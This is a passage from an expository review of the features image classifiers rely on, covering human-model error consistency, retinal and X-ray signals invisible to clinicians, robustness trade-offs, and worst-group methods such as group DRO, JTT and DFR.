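The features a network relies on also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of images and found that networks for medical images tended to rely more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture. Fields and residential areas differ mainly in surface patterns, so texture is a reasonable feature to use for telling them apart.

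### Preferring a cue and relying on it

Conflict and suppression measure different things. The simple classifier that uses a cow's shape and the grass under it illustrates the difference. Its score is a·x1 + (1−a)·x2, with a = 0.6, where x1 is the shape and x2 is the grass. In training, x1 and x2 both always equal the label y.

Removing the shape by setting x1 to zero leaves a score of 0.4·y, and removing the grass leaves 0.6·y. Both scores still give the right answer, so a suppression test would show that the classifier stays accurate when either cue is removed. When the shape matches the label and the grass points the other way, the score is 0.2·y, so a conflict test would show a 100% preference for shape. Randomising the shape, as Shah and colleagues did with their artificial features, lowers accuracy to 50%, while randomising the grass has no effect. All three tests would give the same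 results at a = 0.51, where the two cues have almost equal weight.

A suppression test can show whether a classifier needs a cue while the others are intact, but it underestimates how much the classifier relies on that cue when other cues carry the same information. A conflict test shows which cue determines the classifier's answer at the strengths the experimenter chose, and it can make a slight difference in weight look like a complete preference. Neither result is a general measure of what a classifier uses on ordinary photographs.

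Both methods also use pictures unlike any in the training data. Networks that do equally well on ordinary photographs can differ on such pictures, as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 did. Small differences between networks in these tests may come from the random seed, so comparisons based on one trained copy of each architecture need some caution.

### Whether models and people make the same errors

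Another approach leaves the choice of features open and compares mistakes. If a model recognised objects in the same way as people, it should find the same pictures difficult. Error consistency measures this as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of images on which the model and the person are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. For accuracies p and q, c_exp equals p·q + (1−p)(1−q). Suppose a model and a person each get 90 of 100 images right, so c_exp is 0.82. If they share five of their ten errors, they agree on 90 images, and κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about one, and κ would be zero.

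Three studies compare models with people on different material. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 sets of distorted or stylised images that people had seen for 200 milliseconds. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compares 45 models with ten people on 80 filled silhouettes. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 models with 153 people on questions about images.

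On the distorted images, error consistency between people averaged 0.43, and the two models closest to people scored 0.31 and 0.28. On silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those matched people's errors as closely as people match one another's. The other 30 had a median error consistency with people that was 78% of the human level. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the four, but with only 80 images, its lead over the human figure is within the margin of error.

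A model can exceed the level of agreement between people, which researchers often call a ceiling. People make some errors through inattention, so a model that always gave the most typical human response would agree with each person more than two people agree with each other. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible score on their benchmark is 0.674.

High accuracy also limits how high κ can be. Suppose a person gets 72% of the images right and a model gets 90%. Even if the person misses every image that the model misses, κ is only 0.44. A model that is always right has a κ of zero, whatever features it uses. A low κ for a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its features differ from people's. But on the silhouettes, several models matched the four leaders in accuracy and still had a much lower κ, so accuracy doesn't explain all of the difference.

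### Blurred images

Wolff and colleagues found that blurring test images to remove fine detail made a large CLIP model's errors more like people's, without retraining the model. Error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.37, and shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96, the human value. Accuracy on the distorted images fell from 78% to 72%, also the human value. A filter optimised for error consistency also removed mostly fine detail and raised error consistency to 0.38, though the researchers fitted and tested it on the same images.

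They attribute this to the optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing, which weaken fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. The best blur was close to the known sensitivity of human vision at 200 milliseconds. The model had been using detail that the people in the experiment could hardly see. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that a network can classify photographs from their highest frequencies alone.

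The experiment also shows that a shape-bias score depends on the input as well as on the features a model has learned. The model's weights did not change, so its learned features were the same, and only which of them the input could activate was different. Earlier researchers had attributed the human-like behaviour of Imagen, an image generator that can also serve as a classifier, to learning to generate images. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, and when Wolff and colleagues shrank the images for the CLIP model in the same way, its error consistency rose to 0.35, above Imagen's 0.31.

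### How the human reference varies

A single score comparing a model with people hides differences between images and viewing conditions. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regrouped distorted images of the same kind by how difficult people found them. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately difficult images, but less human-like errors on very difficult ones. Under strong blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. Models trained on images and text did well at both levels of difficulty. Xu and colleagues left out images on which people were only guessing, because comparing errors means little there.

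They report that no model came close to the agreement between people, and infer that people share more features with one another than with models. Their models were mostly older networks, and Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes show that the gap is not universal. The inference from errors to features is also uncertain. Two systems can use the same features but weigh them differently, and so fail on different images. They can also fail on the same images while using different features, if the same distortion destroys both. Athreya and Malladi state that similar behaviour does not imply similar internal mechanisms.

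In Kang and colleagues' study, people who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question answered 66.9% correctly. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted, accuracy was 81.0%. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people in the brief condition, but only six did in the untimed one. The average κ between one person and the majority of the others was 0.37 in the brief condition and 0.63 in the untimed one. Models that process the image separately from the question made errors most like those of people who had only glimpsed it. Models that process both together resembled, on average, people who had looked at their own pace. The overlap could still be small. SigLIP, which processes the image separately, disagreed with the majority of the people who had glimpsed the images on about 370 of the 960 questions, while unrelated errors would have produced about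 430 disagreements (κ of about 0.13).

Some of the disagreement between models and people came from the size at which the pictures were shown. Eleven of the stronger models correctly answered some questions that most people got wrong, and 76% of these questions came from three benchmarks that made up only 30% of the material. Many of these questions are about small details in large pictures, which people may not have been able to make out at the size shown. In such cases, a model may use the same feature that a person would have used if they could have seen it.

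### Changing only the training objective

Most of these comparisons involve models that differ in architecture, size and data at once. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) kept all three fixed and varied the training objective. The objectives ranged from only predicting labels, as in standard training, to only learning which images are probable, with different mixtures of the two in between.

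On all six comparisons with people, including error consistency and shape bias, the most human-like network was one that had learned both to classify images and to model them whole. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a network can lower its classification loss using local texture, while modelling whole images also requires it to capture how the parts fit together. This agrees with Jacobsen and colleagues' argument that log-loss does not train a network to account for everything in a picture. The errors of the networks that learned both tasks were still less like people's than Imagen's were, though Imagen is much larger and learned from far more data.

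One of the six comparisons was between the parts of an image that people and networks use to recognise an object. People clicked on the parts of photographs that helped them, and their clicks produced importance maps, which developers can also use in training. The networks' relevance maps matched these best when the training objective gave a weight of 0.3 to modelling the images and 0.7 to predicting the labels. The maps only show locations, and one location can hold several features. If people recognise a cat by the outline of its ears and a network uses the texture of their fur, both maps will highlight the ears.

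## Should a model be held to the features people use?

People object to a model's features for three reasons: the features may fail in new settings, someone may be able to exploit them, or people may be unable to understand them. These complaints are easy to confuse. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, writes that in machine learning "non-robust" means incomprehensible to humans. But Ilyas and colleagues define the term by small changes to the input, not by human understanding.

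### Three separate complaints

A feature can fail in new settings even if everyone understands it and nobody is attacking the model. For example, the snow behind the wolves is easy to understand, and no invisible change to a photograph can add or remove it, but a classifier that relies on snow can mistake a husky standing in it for a wolf.

A feature can also be clear and reliable but easy to exploit. Freiesleben mentions a model for which buying a bird could make someone eligible for a loan. Suppose that people with more pets repay their loans more often, even in new towns and later years. The feature works well as long as applicants don't know about it. But having pets does not cause repayment, so an applicant who buys a bird gets a better score without becoming a better borrower. If many applicants do this, the link weakens and the feature fails in new data as well.

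Finally, a feature can be stable and hard to manipulate but mean nothing to people. By Goh's formula, a weighted sum of pixels withstands small changes if ordinary images vary a lot along it, even if it has no name or recognisable appearance. Some signals in medical images come close to this, although researchers have tested them in new hospitals rather than against attackers.

### Buckner's case for unfamiliar features

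Buckner starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well, yet people expect future emeralds to be green. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because their practices have long relied on it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that was useful for survival.

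Quine's answer gives people a reason to trust the features they notice, but no reason to think that other features won't work. Buckner suggests that networks may find some of these. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to people can have real colour differences that are striking to a bird. In protein folding, the first version of AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that it used complex patterns spread along the whole protein chain, like the faint patterns in photographs.

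However, a pattern can predict something without being part of it. Buckner calls such patterns artefacts. A lens flare indicates where the light source is, but its shape comes largely from the camera. Flickering sunlight in one German forest reliably gave Buckner a visual migraine aura, so the aura predicted the forest perfectly without being part of it. Whether a pattern counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. For example, the director J.J. Abrams wanted the hundreds of lens flares in his *Star Trek* film.

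Machine learning therefore needs a theory of artefacts, and Buckner proposes three ways to develop one:

- classify the features that people cannot understand, and find out which design choices produce each kind
- train very different models on the same data and see whether the same feature appears
- test whether intervening on the feature changes anything else.

Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods was a test of the second kind. Non-robust features did badly in it, but they may still predict the label. The third test is too strict for diagnosis, because a measles rash is good evidence of measles even though treating the rash does not cure the disease. Buckner accepts that some sciences may need a weaker test. For diagnosis, a better test would be whether the feature changes when the disease does.

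### Sex in retinal photographs

Ophthalmologists cannot normally tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks to do so on photographs from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, and on 999 patients of EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. The AUC (area under the curve) was 0.97 in both groups, meaning that a randomly chosen man's photograph had a 97% chance of getting a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

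Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) used a tool that requires no programming and reported an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank. Accuracy was 86.5% on UK Biobank and 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, which used a different camera. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) found an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed clinical population in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*.

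The signal is therefore present in more than one dataset, but it is less reliable in some groups of patients. At Moorfields, accuracy was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea, the centre of sharp vision, and 69.4% for eyes with disease there. Korot and colleagues infer that the network uses the fovea. Accuracy could also have fallen because disease changed other parts of the eye or made the photographs too unlike the training data.

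Poplin and colleagues used attention maps to look for the features their networks relied on. The maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But they were produced with smaller, less powerful networks, so the more accurate ones may have used other features. Features that people have named account for only part of the accuracy. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.78 in young adults for a combination of measures such as colour, the shape of the disc and the position of an artery.

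Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network to find new features. They trained it to tell men's retinas from women's on a few thousand photographs, studied heatmaps and pictures that exaggerated what it treated as male or female, and listed 14 possible differences. Nine were significant in 100 new photographs, and five of those were significant again in 400 more. In both sets, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points, more vessel coverage in one quadrant, and a darker area around the optic disc.

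They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists in about 15 minutes. Given one male and one female retina, the ophthalmologists picked the male one 51.6% of the time before the training and 65.9% after it. A group of 31 people without medical expertise improved by the same amount. These percentages can be compared directly with an AUC because both measure success on random pairs. The training included 50 practice pairs with feedback, so participants may also have picked up other cues.

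Most of the signal remains unexplained. In the final test, the largest of the five differences was 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurements follow normal distributions, a difference of that size gives an AUC of 0.58, and all five together would give about 0.65 if they were independent. An AUC of 0.97 requires a difference of 2.66 standard deviations. Delavari and colleagues showed that the five differences exist in people's eyes, but did not show that the network relies on them. To test that, someone would have to edit the photographs, for example by darkening the area around the disc, and see whether the network's outputs change.

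The features a model uses may also vary between groups of patients. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* found that, in people with diabetic eye disease, heatmaps highlighted the central retina in women and the optic disc and vessels in men.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists cannot identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray either. In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients described themselves as Black, White or Asian. They treat race as a social and political category, not a biological one. On three large American collections, the AUC for Black patients was 0.97 to 0.99. When they tested a network trained on one collection on another, the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98. Networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck,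 generally with somewhat lower AUCs.

The researchers tested several possible explanations:

- Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55.
- The recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and the networks did just as well on patients with no findings.
- Breast density and age together gave 0.61 for mammograms.
- Dimming the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96.

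The signal was spread across the image. The networks did almost as well after the researchers blanked out any one of nine squares, and most squares on their own gave an AUC above 0.8. Performance also stayed high when the images kept only fine detail and were so degraded that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

These tests make any single explanation unlikely but do not exclude a combination. About 45 independent cues with an AUC of 0.61 each would together reach 0.97, by the same calculation as for the retina. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that many features could add up in this way. They think scanner settings and technicians' habits are not enough to explain the result, partly because the networks worked at other hospitals. But networks that relied on a practice common to many American hospitals would also have worked there.

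Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease, froze its features and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. They conclude that networks are likely to use such cues in their diagnoses, but the experiment shows only that the network contains information about race. It does not test whether the network uses that information to diagnose disease. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour and shape even from untrained networks, so the result should also be compared with the same test on an untrained network.

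Even so, if a diagnostic model misclassified Black patients because of this signal, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays could not see why. The problem would be worse if the signal were reliable in new hospitals, because the model could repeat the same unfair errors there. The model's use of the signal would be unacceptable even if people could understand it.

### What would make such a signal legitimate

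Whether a signal is legitimate depends on what it is used for. Poplin and colleagues also predicted heart attacks and other major cardiac events within five years, with an AUC of 0.70 from the photographs, compared with 0.72 from a standard risk calculator and 0.66 from age alone. The networks could estimate a person's age to within 3.3 years on average, so much of their success could come from age, which a doctor already knows. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) examined this kind of indirect prediction in 3,000 participants in Qatar.

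A retinal signal for heart disease would have to improve predictions among people of the same age, sex and blood pressure. It should also keep working with other cameras and in other populations, and change as the disease develops. An average can hide failures, so developers also need to compare error rates between groups. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove racial information from the images, so they recommend checking for unequal results this way and training models to equalise them.

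None of these tests requires anyone to understand the feature. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes arguments that understanding can even mislead. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats should have helped patients after a heart attack, according to the accepted mechanism, but they increased deaths. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and surrounding tissue in cancer patients because they believed this would prevent recurrence, but clinical trials later showed that theory to be false.

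### The case for understandable features

Outcome tests cover only the situations that someone thought to test. An explanation could reveal a problem earlier, as it did with the snow and the source tag, but Ilyas and colleagues argue that explanations cannot do this for every model. A faithful explanation has to describe the features that the model relies on. If people cannot grasp those features, any explanation they can understand will leave out part of what determines the answer. On this view, no explanation method applied after training can solve the problem, so developers must influence which features the model learns.

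This argument is sound, but the range of features people can grasp can grow. Before 2023 the ophthalmologists could not describe the differences between male and female retinas, and afterwards they could use some of those differences. Software can also count vessel branches that a person would struggle to count by eye. The argument still applies to whatever remains unexplained, which for the retina is most of the signal.

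More capable models do not seem to learn more understandable features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision transformers, including two trained on class labels and four foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders and showed people pictures that strongly activated each feature. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture or described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

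On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, the larger label-trained model scored 86. The four foundation models, which were about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of their features also matched the pictures less well and varied more from person to person. People were not good at noticing when they had misunderstood a feature. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score.

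Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, because none of the correlations between them was significant. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant. Interpretability's correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, and those with the ability to divide a picture into labelled regions were between −0.54 and −0.77. The study therefore provides no evidence that more capable models have more understandable features, but it cannot rule out that they are harder to understand.

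The label-trained models did best, even though training on labels alone does not reward features that people understand. The method may have favoured these models, because the researchers selected features by their importance for classifying ImageNet pictures. Features that responded to small, well-defined areas were also easier to understand. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored 79.6 on the clicking task, compared with 71 for DINOv2.

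### What restricting features costs

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic argument that robustness can reduce accuracy. In its example, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, and small changes cannot reverse it. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

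Suppose the strong feature matches the label y with probability p = 0.95, and there are d = 10,000 weak features, each with mean ηy, where η = 0.03. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy, while the average of the weak features gives 99.9%. An attacker who moves every weak feature by only 0.06 against the label changes their mean from ηy to −ηy, and the accuracy of the average falls to 0.1%.

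No classifier can avoid this conflict. If its ordinary accuracy is 1 − δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

δ·p/(1 − p).

With 99% ordinary accuracy, this is 19%. The reason is that an attacked example whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. To be more than 95% accurate, a classifier must sometimes rely on the weak features instead of the strong one, which the attacker can exploit.

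The conflict disappears if the strong feature is always right, because a classifier can then use it alone. The accuracy lost to a restriction therefore depends on how well the permitted features predict by themselves. People recognise most objects in photographs without the faint patterns, so a model limited to visible features could in principle be very accurate. In practice, the adversarially trained networks in Ilyas and colleagues' and Zhang and colleagues' experiments were about four to six points less accurate than the ordinary ones. That loss comes from one training method, which does not limit a network to features that people use.

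Restricting which features a model can use can also improve its accuracy where it matters. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed words that would not carry over to other texts, accuracy on new web pages improved.

Limiting a model to the features people use reduces accuracy most on tasks people cannot do. Given one male and one female eye, a model limited to the retinal differences that ophthalmologists have learned to see would probably identify the male eye about two-thirds of the time, while Poplin and colleagues' networks could do so 97% of the time.

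## What has to be added to accuracy to steer the choice of features?

Training on labels only partly determines which features a network uses, so a developer who wants it to use a particular feature has to supply extra information. Researchers have used sets of changes that should not affect the answer, labels for the shortcut, guesses about which examples are exceptions to it, a small balanced dataset, and maps of the image parts that people find important. Most of these methods date from 2022 or earlier, and recent comparisons show that their success depends heavily on how many exceptions the developer has.

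### Changes that should not matter

In adversarial training, the developer picks a set Δ of changes to the input that must not affect the answer, such as all changes below a certain Euclidean length. Training then solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the log-loss and E is the average over the training examples. Each training step has two parts. A search such as PGD looks for the permitted change that raises the loss on each image most, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The search makes training several times slower.

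A linear classifier shows how this affects the choice of features. The worst input change of length ε lowers every margin by ε·‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Suppose two features always match the label in sign, but one is ±1 and the other is ±0.1. The classifier needs a weight of 3 on the first feature or 30 on the second to reach a margin of 3, and the log-loss is 0.049 either way. If an attacker can move the input by 0.2, the margin falls to 2.4 with the first feature and −3 with the second, which raises the loss to 0.087 and 3.05 respectively. No weight on the second feature helps, because each unit of weight adds 0.1 to the margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.2.

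The choice of Δ therefore acts as a prior, a preference among features that the developer sets before training. Ilyas and colleagues argue that developers must build human priors into training if they want models that are both robust and interpretable. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training made the network far more robust but slightly reduced its ordinary accuracy.

This prior covers only changes in Δ, so a network can withstand every permitted attack and still classify birds by their backgrounds. Yin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary ones on images with artificial fog or reduced contrast. These changes are large in Euclidean distance, but people can usually still recognise the object.

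### How average accuracy hides a failing group

For a shortcut such as the background, developers can instead mark the examples where the shortcut fails. In Waterbirds, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A classifier's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group it classifies worst, and can be far below its average accuracy.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard network's accuracy on each group. The table applies those figures to 10,000 new photographs, with the groups in roughly the same proportions as in the training data.

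| Group | Photographs | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7,300 | 99.3% | 51 |
| Waterbirds on water | 2,200 | 96.3% | 81 |
| Landbirds on water | 400 | 73.3% | 107 |
| Waterbirds on land | 100 | 72.6% | 27 |
| All | 10,000 | 97.3% | 266 |

The network misclassifies more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land, but these mistakes make up only 27 of its 266 errors. Even if it misclassified every waterbird on land, its average accuracy would still be 96.6%. The network as it stands would drop to an average accuracy of 85.4% if all four groups were equally common.

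### Training on the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of (average loss in group g).

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) requires a group label for every training example, but the trained network does not need group labels to make predictions. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. After an example from group g, it multiplies q_g by e^(η·loss), rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and multiplies the gradient step by q_g. With η = 0.01, if one group's loss stays at 2 and another's at 0.1, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by a factor of about 6.7 after 100 updates of each.

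At first the method achieved little. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and only 56 of them show waterbirds on land. A ResNet-50 could fit all the training images, which left almost no loss in any group for the new objective to reduce. Worst-group accuracy on new images was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for standard training. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both methods.

Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly by raising the weight decay from its usual 0.0001 to 1. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with standard training. A network that cannot fit everything gets the lowest average loss by fitting the smallest group poorly, which group DRO prevents.

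The smallest group still had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. To offset this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. With C = 2, their best setting, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only about 0.03 for the landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%. Average accuracy was then 93.5%, against 97.0% for standard training, so a developer who compared the two networks by average accuracy would have picked the one with lower worst-group accuracy.

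A simpler method is to give small groups a larger fixed weight. This reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but failed on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is the presence of words such as "never". Fixed weights scored 64.8% on the worst group there, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO. Small groups are not always the hardest, and fixed weights cannot adjust to that. Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed weights give the same solution as group DRO if the loss is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum. For other losses, including those of deep networks, there may be no such weights.

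Group DRO protects only the groups someone has labelled. A good result also doesn't prove the network ignores the shortcut, as *BiasFlow* (2026) points out. The earlier layers may still compute the background, and the network may still use it in ways these four groups don't reveal.

### Guessing the groups from early errors

Group labels for a whole training set are expensive. For CivilComments, someone would have to record every demographic group that each comment mentions. Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, guesses the exceptions instead:

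1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop before it has memorised the exceptions.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on all the data, with each listed example repeated λ times.

The second network therefore minimises λ times the total loss on the listed examples plus the total loss on the rest.

On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for standard training and 91.4% for group DRO. Over four datasets, it closed an average of 75% of the gap between those two methods, and its average accuracy was 4.2 points below the best. Others have had less success with it on Waterbirds. Puli and colleagues barely improved on standard training, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lists 83.8%.

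The list of errors doesn't consist mainly of exceptions. It included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19.1% of the list. By the rates that Liu and colleagues report, about half of the listed images showed waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. They suggest that the first network did badly on these because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, but replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group left it at 86%. The method seems to work mainly by correcting the balance between groups, and which images from each group are on the list seems to matter little.

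On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell if the first network trained for fewer than 40 or more than 60 passes through the data. If it trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and the list no longer contains them. Updating the list every ten passes while the second network trained also lowered worst-group accuracy, to 77.1%. Liu and colleagues had no theory of why the list should stay fixed.

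Developers still need some group labels to find the right settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% when they used group labels. A small labelled set is enough. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images worked as well as the full set, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also selects the best version of every method by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to train without group labels.

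### Guessing the groups from memorisation

A more recent method keeps standard training but changes the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses two auxiliary networks to choose a small part of the training set. The first is meant to learn only the shortcut. After each pass, every example gets a new weight of e^(−loss/median loss), so examples the network already fits count for more. If the median loss is 0.1, an example with a loss of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.61, while an exception to the shortcut with a loss of 1 gets 0.00005.

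The second network is meant to learn what the first one missed. During its training, the algorithm adds the logarithms of the first network's probabilities to the second network's scores. Suppose the first network gives any bird on land a 99% probability of being a landbird. The logarithms are −0.01 for "landbird" and −4.61 for "waterbird", so adding them favours "landbird" by 4.6. For a real landbird on land, this already gives the right answer, and the second network has little left to learn from the image. For a waterbird on land, the second network has to use the bird itself to score "waterbird" more than 4.6 above "landbird".

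Each example's loss, averaged over all the passes, measures how difficult the example was for each network. These averages take less compute than the memorisation score they replace, which measures how much a network's answer on an example depends on having trained on that example. The algorithm keeps the images that were difficult for the first network, since these are probably exceptions. It then adds images that were easy for the first network and of varying difficulty for the second, until it has 10% of the data.

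A standard network trained on this tenth of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, slightly below the 92.7% from a random tenth balanced using true group labels. Training on all the images with the classes balanced gave 81.2%, and training on a random tenth gave 62.2%. On coloured digits whose colour matched the label 99.5% of the time, the method reached 83.4%, compared with 71.7% for the balanced tenth, though the balanced tenth's result varied a lot between runs.

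Both this method and Just Train Twice assume that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that no general theory yet justifies this assumption, although the network learned the shortcut first in their XOR task.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers have extracted. Suppose this sum is 3·(background) + 1·(bird), where the background is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the bird is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. A waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird even though it has extracted the right feature, because that feature has too little weight.

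Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes the earlier layers and retrains only the last one, using a small dataset in which all the groups are the same size. In this dataset the background predicts the correct label only half the time, so log-loss is lowest when its weight is zero and the classifier relies on the bird. DFR's published accuracy on Waterbirds is 92.1% for the worst group and 96.7% on average. The average is higher than group DRO's, and retraining a single layer takes little time. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) extends the idea to the step that combines features from different parts of an image, and reports better results than DFR on six image datasets.

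The method can't help if the earlier layers never extracted the core feature, as happened in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task when exceptions were extremely rare. A developer also needs enough exceptions to build the balanced set. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which argues for a rival method, objects that a few examples cannot represent the variety within a group, and that each added shortcut makes the groups smaller. With two classes and three shortcuts that can each be present or absent, there are 16 groups, and the size of the smallest group limits how many examples the balanced set can take from each.

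### Comparisons with few exceptions

On Waterbirds, group DRO, DFR and the memorisation-guided method all have published worst-group accuracies of about 92%, but they differ more on other data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* tests them on UrbanCars-B, where group DRO scored 71.3%, DFR 77.5% and the memorisation-guided method 84.3%, compared with 66.0% for standard training. On MetaShift, group DRO improved on standard training by less than a point, which is well within the variation between runs. The paper proposes one of the methods it compares, but its results suggest that success on Waterbirds is a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

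Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods under much harder conditions. For most of their tests, they had 800 training images with only eight in each minority group, and 200 validation images with two in each. They did not include Just Train Twice, but they compared DFR and group DRO with methods that use explanations of the network's answers. Two of these did especially well:

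- RR-ClArC finds a direction in a layer's outputs that separates images with the shortcut from images without it. It then penalises the network for being sensitive to changes in that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the network was relying on something irrelevant, so the edited image joins the training data under its original label.

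The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for five of the nine tests. The shortcut was the opacity of a watermark in the smiling test, gender in the blond-hair test, a colour cast that depends on the hospital in the two tissue-slide tests, and size in the follicle test. In the second tissue-slide test, only one group was rare.

| Task | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
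|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Tissue slides, two rare groups | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Tissue slides, one rare group | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over the groups in six of the nine tests. However, Bender also helped to devise it, and it had the advantage of information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. Even so, CFKD lowered accuracy on the worst group in one of the tissue-slide tests.

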